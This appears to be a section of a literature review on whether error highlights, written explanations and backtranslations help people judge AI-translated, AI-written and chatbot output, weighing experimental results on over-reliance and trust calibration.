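Error highlights often mark correct text (a false alarm) or leave an error unmarked (a miss). *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), a study of automatic error marking in translations, reports one setting in which 85.3% of the marked words were false alarms (a precision of 14.7%) and 61.7% of the erroneous words were missed (a recall of 38.3%).

Professional translators also disagree about what counts as an error, so these figures are better than they look. F1, a common summary measure, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Without a reference translation, the larger version of xCOMET had an F1 of 0.23 on Chinese to English and 0.30 on English to German. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translators with each other on the same two language pairs and found scores of 0.31 to 0.35. The two studies used different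 texts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that xCOMET is not very far behind a second human annotator.

*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) scored the uncertainty method against six translators' separate edits of the same Italian text. It used average precision, which is higher when the most uncertain words are the ones the translator changed. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.31 depending on the translator, compared with 0.06 to 0.22 for random marking. The method beat chance for all six, but much of the spread came from how heavily each person edited. The same highlight can be a false alarm for one translator and mark a necessary correction for another.

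How often a model misses errors depends on the type of error, and a larger model does not always miss fewer. Guerreiro and colleagues planted errors in translations that xCOMET had found faultless. In the Chinese-to-English set, the larger version failed to flag 0.2% of translations with a negation error, but 17% of those in which a tool had masked some words and filled the gap with others. The smaller version failed to flag 5% of the translations with replaced words.

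*SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for individual spans of a language model's answer, warns that uncertainty methods based on consistency give the lowest uncertainty to confident hallucinations, where the model repeats the same false claim every time. The paper also warns that someone who sees a partly highlighted answer may reasonably infer that the rest has been checked.

Some people do read the absence of a warning this way. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels that give the AI's confidence in a whole answer. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Eight interviews are too few to show how common this reading is, but it makes an error that the highlights miss more dangerous than the same error with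 no highlights at all, because the person may stop looking.

### Professional translators with and without highlights

Sarti and colleagues ran the most thorough test of highlights in translation, with 42 professionals working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six of them, three per language, first corrected the machine translations. Their corrections became the human-made highlights, which marked a minor error where two of the three translators had changed the text and a major error where all three had. Another 24 did the main editing task, and the last 12 judged the results.

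The 24 editors all worked on the same 64 documents, a mix of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. They saw either no highlights, highlights from xCOMET, uncertainty-based highlights or the human-made ones. The researchers balanced the groups by editing speed, but splitting the editors across four conditions and two languages left only three in each group.

No kind of highlight made editing systematically faster, and differences between individual translators mattered far more. Two-thirds of the translators who had seen highlights were slower with them on biomedical texts than in their own later work without them (up to twice as slow), and the same proportion were faster on social media posts (up to three times as fast). Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in biomedical texts prompted translators to check terminology, while those in social media posts often marked style issues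 that were quick to fix. They also write that highlights sped up the Italian translators, but the statistical model they cite predicts editing time, and its terms for Italian translators with highlights are positive, which points to slower editing.

The effects on the text itself were larger but inconsistent:

| | No highlights | Human-made | Uncertainty-based | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text edited, Italian | 5% | 12% | 13% | 16% |
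| Share of text edited, Dutch | 14% | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| Major errors left, Italian (55 before editing) | 19 | 6 | 42 | 28 |
| Major errors left, Dutch (39 before editing) | 24 | 32 | 18 | 30 |
| Planted critical errors with a highlight | – | 65% | 100% | 62% |
| Planted critical errors corrected | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

No type of highlight reduced major errors in both Italian and Dutch. The human-made highlights did very well in Italian but badly in Dutch, and the uncertainty-based ones did the reverse. The error counts are averages per translator on a sample of 148 segments.

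Italian translators with highlights edited more than twice as much as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights edited about a third less than those without. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may be involved, but the two groups without highlights may simply have been unusual. Editing rates with highlights were fairly similar in both languages (9% to 16%), so the contrast comes mostly from the rates without them, which were 5% for Italian and 14% for Dutch. Each of those two rates comes from only three translators, and individual habits vary widely. On social media posts, one of the three Dutch translators without highlights changed 7% of the text and another changed 32%.

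### Accurate marks or an urge to edit?

If translators often edit highlighted words, it may be because the highlights are accurate or because people feel they ought to change whatever is marked. To separate the two, Sarti and colleagues used a method they call projection, comparing each set of highlights with the edits of translators who had seen none. These translators can't have been reacting to the highlights, so any overlap reflects where the highlights fell.

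The table shows how many times more likely marked text was to be edited than unmarked text. "Shown" is based on edits by people who saw those highlights, and "projected" is based on edits by people who saw no highlights.

| Highlights | Italian, shown | Italian, projected | Dutch, shown | Dutch, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 4.62 | 6.00 | 4.33 | 2.55 |
| Uncertainty-based | 2.27 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 1.83 |
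| xCOMET | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.33 |
| Random | – | 1.20 | – | 1.14 |

All the projected figures are higher than those for random marks, so every kind of highlight tended to mark text that professionals would have changed unprompted. In Dutch, the figures are higher when people saw the highlights, which means the highlights also drew edits to the marked text.

Dutch translators with xCOMET's highlights concentrated more of their edits in marked text mainly because they edited less of the unmarked text. They edited 7% of the unmarked text, compared with 12% for colleagues without highlights. In the marked text, they edited 24%, close to the 28% that their colleagues changed in the same places. The other two kinds of highlight led to the same drop in edits to unmarked text. This drop would be expected if people assumed that unmarked text was free of errors.

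The Italian results are harder to explain by an urge to edit marked words. The three translators who saw xCOMET's highlights edited marked text twice as often as their colleagues (28% against 14%), but they edited unmarked text three and a half times as often (14% against 4%). Perhaps the highlights made them suspicious of the whole translation, or they would have edited more anyway.

Projection is also an imperfect test of accuracy because it treats the edits of people without highlights as the standard, and those people miss errors too. When they left a marked word unchanged, the mark may have been a false alarm, or they may have missed a real error.

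### The planted errors

The clearest evidence that highlights helped comes from 13 critical errors, such as swapped numbers and dropped negations, that Sarti and colleagues planted in the translations. Translators corrected 44% of these errors without highlights and 60% to 63% with them. Sarti and colleagues describe this as 16–20% more errors corrected, but that difference is in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 40%.

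The gain with xCOMET's highlights came from errors that it marked. Translators corrected the six errors it marked in both languages 78% of the time, compared with 61% without highlights. For the four errors it marked in only one language, the rates were 52% and 21%. For the three it missed in both languages, they were 36% and 39%. One of those three was a piece of added text, which all six translators without highlights corrected, but only three of the six with xCOMET's highlights did. Highlights that miss an error could lead translators to overlook it, though one error and six translators per group are weak evidence that this happened.

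The uncertainty method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators still left 40% of them uncorrected. They may have learned to ignore the highlights because this method also marked a lot of text that needed no change. The human-made highlights left out about a third of the planted errors because the professionals who produced them had missed those errors.

Each of these percentages comes from only six translators, so one unusually careful or careless person could move a figure by several points. The improvement appears with all three kinds of highlight, which makes a fluke less likely, but all three were compared with the same six translators who worked without highlights.

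Most translators rated the highlights as reasonably accurate but of little use for speed or quality, and they rated human-made highlights no higher. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Most also said that highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, though the results for the planted errors suggest they had. Translators can't notice this benefit themselves, because they don't know which errors they would have missed without the highlights.

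### Highlights in generated code

Research on code had already shown that it matters what a highlight is meant to predict. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct three flawed pieces of AI-written Python. Each programmer corrected one piece without highlights, one with highlights on tokens the AI had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same code beforehand.

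The low-probability highlights produced many false alarms. They often fell on the start of a function or on a new variable's name, where the model has many equally good options and so gives each a low probability. In one task, they also missed obvious errors, such as an "end" command, which Python doesn't have.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
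| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79% | 81% | 87% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the low-probability ones, which were no better than having no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The likely-edit highlights were close to a best case because they came from people who had already corrected the same code.

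The human-made highlights in QE4PE had the same origin, but they didn't speed up translators. One difference is that the programmers could run their code to see whether a change had worked. In one task, the only highlight was on a stray "0", and deleting it was enough to pass every test. Stopping there was risky, though, because the code still failed in a case the tests didn't cover.

More recent tools build on this result. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) pairs faulty AI-written code with the smallest change that fixes it, so that confidence estimates can reflect what needs changing. *HiLDe* (2025) highlights uncertain code only where the alternatives would change the code's meaning, and lets the programmer explore those alternatives with short explanations.

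### Highlights in chatbot answers

Low-probability highlights have also had mixed results in chatbot advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. People answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that was right about half the time, and answered again. One group saw the advice with improbable words marked in pink or red. Another saw plain advice followed by a standing reminder to verify it. Bo and colleagues then looked at the cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

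| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Highlights | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |

Highlights significantly reduced over-reliance, but people also followed right advice less often, though this drop could be due to chance. They had become warier of the advice in general, with little sign that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. On this task, only the reminder, a single fixed sentence, significantly improved appropriate reliance. No change significantly improved it on a second task, in which people guessed how many beans were in a jar.

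The highlights group was also the only one that rated the advice significantly lower than the plain-advice group did on accuracy, helpfulness and confidence-building. LSAT questions are a hard test for this kind of highlight, because a bad argument can consist entirely of probable words. Participants knew that red meant "uncertain", but the researchers didn't tell them that it reflected word probabilities, so a reader could easily think a red word marked a flaw in the reasoning.

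Highlights can also make people more trusting. Warren and colleagues cite *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), in which colouring each part of a chatbot's answer by how factual it was made the answer easier to check and raised trust in it. Higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. *HoT* (2025) uses highlights to link an answer to supporting facts in the question, and warns that they may mislead people into accepting wrong answers. An interface has to make clear whether a colour marks evidence or doubtful text, because people should react to the two in opposite ways.

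### When highlights do help

Highlights help most when the reader can judge the marked text and knows what to do about it. Professional translation evaluators, for example, mark errors as their job, so automatic highlights give them a first draft to accept, correct or delete. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave such evaluators highlights from a system tuned to miss as few errors as possible. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, with no loss of quality.

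Riley and colleagues found smaller savings, of 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German, but also better annotations. Their professional translators kept just under half of the automatic marks unchanged. They also marked about two new errors for every one the system had marked, so they didn't assume that unmarked text was correct.

Even these experts accepted some false alarms. Riley and colleagues planted error marks in text where none of three earlier annotators had found an error. The translators kept 13% of these marks for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few translators accounted for much of this. One kept 79%, while the median was 9% for Chinese to English and 14% for English to German.

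For people without that expertise, more specific highlights can help. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people checked long AI-written answers before passing them to a teammate, and could make only five checks per answer. One version labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, marked specific words or claims, ranked them by priority, and gave a reason for doubt and a suggested next step, such as a web search.

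With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on text that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged the text they checked correctly 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but this difference could be due to chance. Because U-Lens added reasons and suggestions as well as more precise marks, we can't tell from this study how much each contributed. One participant said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully".

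That is a reasonable way to use five checks on a long answer, since the alternative is to guess which sentences to check. The translators in QE4PE could judge every highlight and fix every error, but they had to go through the whole text anyway, so the highlights saved them little searching. The sender of a Spanish notice badly needs help finding errors, but she can't judge the highlights.

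## Written explanations of the AI's answer or assessment

Readers have to work out for themselves what is wrong with highlighted words. A written explanation can describe the problem, but it can also give reasons for a wrong answer, so how much it helps depends largely on what it is meant to explain.

A justification gives reasons for the AI's verdict. If a system labels the sender's Spanish notice safe, the justification might be that the translation keeps the medical meaning of the original. A critique gives reasons against an output, for example that the symptoms are severe in the translation but mild in the original. An explanation of uncertainty gives reasons why the AI's verdict may be wrong, such as two sources that give different dates. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* has a chapter on generating explanations of uncertainty for automated fact-checking.

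Most of the experiments concern justifications, which chatbots write by default. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, attribute this to training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer longer answers. A justification gives reasons why an answer would be right, which may not be how the model arrived at it. Yet 9 of the 16 people Kim and colleagues interviewed took ChatGPT's explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers.

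### Why a fluent justification may reveal little

A language model can usually write a plausible argument for either answer to a yes-or-no question. To make their test material, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct. Their 308 participants rated how well each response justified its answer. When the response had an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

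Bayes' rule shows what such a tie means for the reader. If $E$ is the event that the explanation looks convincing, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid E)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{right})}{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}$$

When convincing explanations are equally common for right and wrong answers, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who knows that the AI is right 80% of the time should still be 80% sure after reading the explanation. But explanations raised participants' average confidence in their final answers, on a scale of 1 to 7, from 4.55 to 5.26 when the AI was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

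The near-perfect tie arose partly because the researchers chose hard questions and prompted for both answers in the same way. A rating of an explanation's overall quality can also miss information in the explanation. For example, a reader may notice a sum that doesn't add up or a claim she knows is false, and such errors should appear more often in arguments for wrong answers.

### More agreement, whether or not the AI is right

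Explanations looked more helpful in early studies. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, people can improve just by agreeing with it more often.

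Bansal and colleagues used AI systems about as accurate as their users. They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions, and learned after each one whether they had been right. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument of up to two sentences for the LSAT questions. One of the researchers adapted the arguments for correct choices from an exam preparation book. The book didn't explain the wrong choices, so the researcher wrote arguments for those in the same style.

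On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations was not significantly better than showing only the AI's confidence. On beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's choice. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's choice had opposite effects that don't show in the average, making people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

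Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a larger swing with text written by a language model. Participants judged claims, half of them true, that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. For each claim, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) used ten Wikipedia passages to give a verdict and explain it. Its verdicts were correct 78% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
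|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

With ChatGPT's explanation, overall accuracy rose from 59% to 74%. People who read the Wikipedia passages themselves were about as accurate but took more than twice as long. When ChatGPT was wrong, though, people who saw its explanation did worse than chance. Each condition had only 16 people. Nobody saw the verdict without an explanation, so the experiment shows that a wrong verdict with an explanation misleads people, but not how much of that effect is due to the explanation.

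### The chatbot experiment of 2025

Kim and colleagues did include answers without explanations or sources. They turned facts from two *National Geographic Kids* books into yes-or-no or either-or questions and kept the 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. One was "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" (no). Each participant answered eight questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. Its answer was either right or wrong, and came with or without a one-paragraph explanation and with or without three links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, in random order. They didn't know that Theta was right half the time, and they got no feedback.

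The last column of the table averages accuracy over right and wrong answers, which were equally common.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones because the questions were picked to mislead intuition.

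Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In the rows without sources, the evidence of an increase for wrong answers is weak, because agreement rose by only 4.6 points. By a rough calculation from the percentages, chance would produce a difference that large about 15% of the time. With sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points. Averaged over both comparisons, explanations raised agreement by about 9 points when Theta was right and about 7 when it was wrong, and a 7-point rise is unlikely to be chance. Explanations therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly, if at all.

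Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without an explanation, participants wanted to ask one 71% of the time when the answer was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28%.

Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none, though the people who clicked may simply have been more careful. The links were also better than a chatbot's often are, because the researchers had checked that they were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

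At the rates in the table, sources alone give higher accuracy than an explanation alone when the AI is right less than about 75% of the time. Above that, an explanation alone gives higher accuracy because it leads people to accept more of the right answers. The break-even point between sources alone and sources with an explanation is about 57%.

### When an explanation contradicts itself

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One of the three said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

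Contradictions therefore reduced over-reliance, but did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation. Participants agreed with about 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with about 73% when there was no explanation. Kim and colleagues had expected most people to be able to spot these contradictions, which appeared in paragraphs of fewer than 180 words.

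The contradictions also occurred naturally, on three questions (the other two were about water in the lungs and skin, and about mammals that lay eggs), and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less believable to begin with. The experiment also couldn't show how people react when a right answer comes with a muddled explanation. If people reject those answers too, contradictions make them more cautious but not much better at choosing.

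The same cue appeared in the fact-checking experiment, though. When people with only ChatGPT's explanation overcame a wrong verdict, they most often (41% of the time) said it was because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where a judge had died and been buried, then listed facts that confirmed it. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting such contradictions automatically and highlighting them. These highlights are promising for people who can read the explanation but know nothing about the subject, because judging a contradiction requires no outside knowledge.

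### Arguing both sides

One way to counter a misleading one-sided argument is to show people the other side too. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that each claim was true and that it was false, and showed people the two arguments side by side. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it had judged correctly (last row of the fact-checking table), so people were misled less by bad advice but also benefited less from good advice.

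Showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time, because it raises people's accuracy by 21 points on claims the AI gets wrong and lowers it by 14 points on claims the AI gets right. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, and at that rate people would be about 69% accurate with both sides and 76% accurate with the single explanation.

Two of the claims show why people struggled. The first claim, which was true, was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it counted *proposed* missions as visits and treated 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13", errors that a careful reader could spot immediately. The second claim, which was false, was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument for it repeated that he was third, and the argument against it correctly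 placed him fifth, but a reader could not tell from the two texts which rank was right.

People mostly chose whichever side seemed stronger. In about a quarter of the reasons they gave, they had noticed that both arguments supported the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one. That was a useful clue in 2023, but a more capable model may be able to argue either side without making this mistake.

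Bansal and colleagues tried a compromise, adaptive explanation. People saw the case for the AI's first choice only when it was confident, and the cases for its first and second choices when it was less confident. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy didn't improve. Once they doubted the AI, they still had to find the right answer themselves. Even so, on the LSAT, 63% of people with adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

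*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who had explanations felt they understood the AI better, considered the explanations more useful, and trusted the AI more. These changes partly accounted for their greater over-reliance on the AI.

### The average effect across many experiments

Meta-analyses pool results from different experiments, usually by converting them to a common scale. The ones below use Hedges' $g$, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations.

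*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$). AI explanations made no significant difference to either figure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on how to divide the work between people and AI. However, their test compares experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these also differed in tasks, participants and AI quality.

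Comparing people within the same study avoids that problem. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled studies in which some people saw only the AI's prediction and others also saw an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by $g = 0.09$ (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, an effect of that size would mean about one more right decision in every hundred.

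Even that may overstate the effect. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as how it assigned people to groups. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it could easily be due to chance. Haag's analysis covered explanations that show which inputs mattered most, what change would have altered the prediction, or which past cases were similar. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The analysis didn't include free-text arguments like ChatGPT's, so it provides only indirect evidence about them.

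Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They checked which of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis told participants the right answer after each case. Only 10 did. People given explanations but not the right answers did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone ($g = -0.31$, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people received both, the estimate was positive ($g = 0.30$), though its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues suggest that people who see the right answers can learn when to believe the AI.

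None of the studies varied this feedback deliberately, so other differences between them could explain the result. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for example, participants learned the right answers and the AI was about as accurate as they were. The teams beat both humans and AI with or without explanations, so the study adds to the average for explanations with feedback even though the explanations contributed nothing. Berger and colleagues did find that the direction of their result held when they accounted for other features of the studies, one at a time. The finding is discouraging either way for the sender of a Spanish notice, because she rarely finds out whether a translation was any good.

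Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, produced the newest and largest synthesis. They had AI agents find and read experiments on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People gained more from AI help when the AI gave an explanation ($p = 0.002$). But this gain is measured against people working alone, so it includes whatever they got from the AI's answer itself. The analysis was also exploratory and made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The result therefore doesn't contradict Haag's finding that explanations add little once people have the answer.

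### Answers that are cheap to check

The averages mix explanations that let people check an answer with explanations that only make it sound right. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people outperform the AI only if it lets them verify the answer. For example, working out whether 8,051 is prime is tedious, but someone told that it equals 83 × 97 can check with one multiplication. Telling them that it "has the properties of a composite number" gives them no way to check.

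The favourable results mostly fit this pattern. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave experts in their own field either an AI's predictions alone or the predictions with a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the AI. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heatmap. The experts could look at the coloured spot and see for themselves whether anything was wrong. A written explanation might work similarly if it directed an expert to the same spot.

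Book reviews were the exception in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw its explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so a bad explanation may have exposed the AI's mistake. People could also have checked the explanation about Brazil by dividing one number by the other, but most evidently didn't.

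This gives critiques an advantage over justifications, because people can usually check a claim about one specific flaw quickly but can rarely do the same for an assurance that nothing is wrong. The sender can check the claim that *graves* means "severe" in half a minute with a dictionary. To check the claim that the whole notice keeps its meaning, she would have to go through every word, and without Spanish she still couldn't do it reliably.

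The explanations in the four-way translation experiment were critiques of this sort, and their weakness was that people who read them held back good translations as well as bad ones. A model that has to comment on a text will usually produce some criticism of it, just as ChatGPT produced an argument against the true claim about Neptune.

The usefulness of a critique depends on how often the critic reports serious errors in good work. Suppose that 8% of translations are harmful and that a critic reports a serious error in 80% of those. If it also reports one in 40% of the good translations, only about 15% of its reports are correct, and a sender who checks them will soon stop checking. If it reports one in 5% of the good translations, 58% of its reports are correct, though it catches the same number of harmful translations. Developers should probably put more effort into getting the model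 to report "no serious errors" when that is true than into getting it to find more flaws.

A false critique does limited damage if it is easy to check. An evaluator who reads both languages can dismiss one in seconds. A sender who doesn't can look up a single word, but she can't judge a critique of tone or grammar, so she must again decide whether to trust the model.

### More accurate models

The models in these experiments are old. The fact-checking study used GPT-3.5, and Kim and colleagues used the summer 2024 version of ChatGPT. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their explanations for the remaining ones may be more convincing.

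Mishra and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT-5.1, to give advice on used-car prices. The explanations alone, averaged over displays with and without the separate assessments, had an effect similar to that of the fuller display. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a drop well within the range of chance. Overall accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher with explanations.

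The gain is larger than Haag's average would suggest, but it came from people agreeing with an AI that was usually right. The effect of explanations on agreement didn't differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Because a quarter of the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show how people behave when errors are rare.

The rates from Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of how a more accurate AI would change the results. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people reacted to it as they did to Theta, their accuracy would be about 65% with bare answers, 71% with sources and 75% with explanations. Explanations would beat sources, the reverse of what happened when Theta was right half the time. But people would still accept 83% of the AI's wrong answers with an explanation, compared with 68% with sources. Explanations would therefore be the better choice for trivia, but perhaps not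 for discharge instructions, where a single error can injure someone. In practice, people who find that an AI is nearly always right may check it even less than Theta's users did.

It is less clear whether newer models are also more persuasive when they are wrong, because the used-car experiment tested only one model. They may be, because the most useful warning sign in the older experiments was an explanation that contradicted itself, and better models should contradict themselves less often. A direct test would have an older and a newer model defend the same wrong answers and compare how often people accept them.

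## Backtranslation

A backtranslation shows the sender her own notice translated into Spanish and back, without giving her a claim to believe or doubt. Mehandru and colleagues note that people routinely check translations this way, perhaps because translation sites let them swap the two languages with one click.

The difficulty is that she wants to judge the first translation but sees the result of two. The second translation, or return pass, can make a good translation look bad or a bad one look good, as in these invented examples:

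| | The return pass adds an error | The return pass repairs an error |
|---|---|---|
| English source | Do not take this medicine on an empty stomach. | Take once a day. |
| Spanish translation | No tome este medicamento en ayunas. | Tome once al día. |
| What the Spanish means | The same as the source | Take eleven a day. |
| Backtranslation | Do not take this medicine while fasting. | Take once a day. |

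*En ayunas* is the usual Spanish for "on an empty stomach", but it literally means "fasting", so the sender might think the Spanish is about religious fasting and withhold a correct instruction. In the other example, the system left the English word "once" in the Spanish sentence, where *once* means "eleven". The system left the word unchanged again when translating back, so the backtranslation matches the original English.

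### Somers's objection

Translation researchers long advised against backtranslation because a good translation can come back garbled and a bad one can come back looking correct. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gave examples of both from Babelfish, a free online translator of the time. Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, but the backtranslation was "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". It translated the idiom "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, but the backtranslation was "tit for tat". Somers added that even two human translators wouldn't reproduce the original word for word, so a difference between the texts proves little.

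Somers then tested whether backtranslation might still work on average, over longer texts. He put four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free systems and back, and compared the results of both passes with reference texts. On BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, the scores for the first translation and the backtranslation had a correlation of −0.04, or essentially none. On a second word-matching score the correlation was 0.61, which he considered nowhere near good enough. In another experiment, he used one of the systems, Freetranslation, on three easy texts (*Goldilocks*, weather bulletins and tourist phrases) and three hard ones (a tourist office's web page and two extracts from parliamentary proceedings). The translations of the easy texts scored somewhat better than those of the hard ones, but the backtranslations all scored about the same.

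This was partly because those systems translated word for word when they couldn't analyse a sentence, and reversing that process recovers most of the original words. Those words raise the BLEU score even when the sentence makes no sense. One backtranslation began "Everyone of which here delighted become us" and still scored well. A reader would not have trusted the translation, and Somers conceded that human judges might have given different results. His experiments provide good evidence against automatic scoring of backtranslations from 2005, but little evidence about how well a person can use one.

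### More confidence, but not better translations

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to use machine translation to write messages in Czech or Estonian, such as a special request on a hotel's booking form. Participants typed in English, saw the translation, and could reword their English as often as they liked before submitting it with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Depending on the message, the screen also showed a backtranslation, highlights on English words that the system had probably mistranslated, suggested paraphrases, or some combination of these. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the translations, also from 1 to 5.

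Across 2,486 messages, backtranslation raised confidence by about 0.6 points. It raised the average quality rating by less than a tenth of a point, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The drafts may explain why quality didn't improve. In a little under a third of cases, participants had tried another complete wording before the one they submitted. When they had only a backtranslation to help them, their final translation matched their own English 0.33 points better than the earlier one had, but their final English matched the message they were supposed to send 0.24 points less well. They seem to have found wordings that were easier to translate but meant something slightly different, although Zouhar and colleagues suspect that some raters marked down harmless rewording. One participant wrote that she taught her son "English", which came out as the Czech for "Englishman", and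 fixed it by writing "English language". Another introduced an error by changing "has expired" to "is out of date", after which the Czech described an identity card that had become obsolete.

People may have been right to feel more confident, since the translations averaged about 4.2 out of 5, although the paper's title makes the extra confidence sound unjustified. A bigger concern is that their confidence hardly depended on how good each translation was (a correlation of 0.14 across all messages). The experiment also measured whether people could improve a translation, which requires finding a better wording, whereas the sender of a health notice can ask for a review instead.

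### Physicians with quality labels or backtranslations

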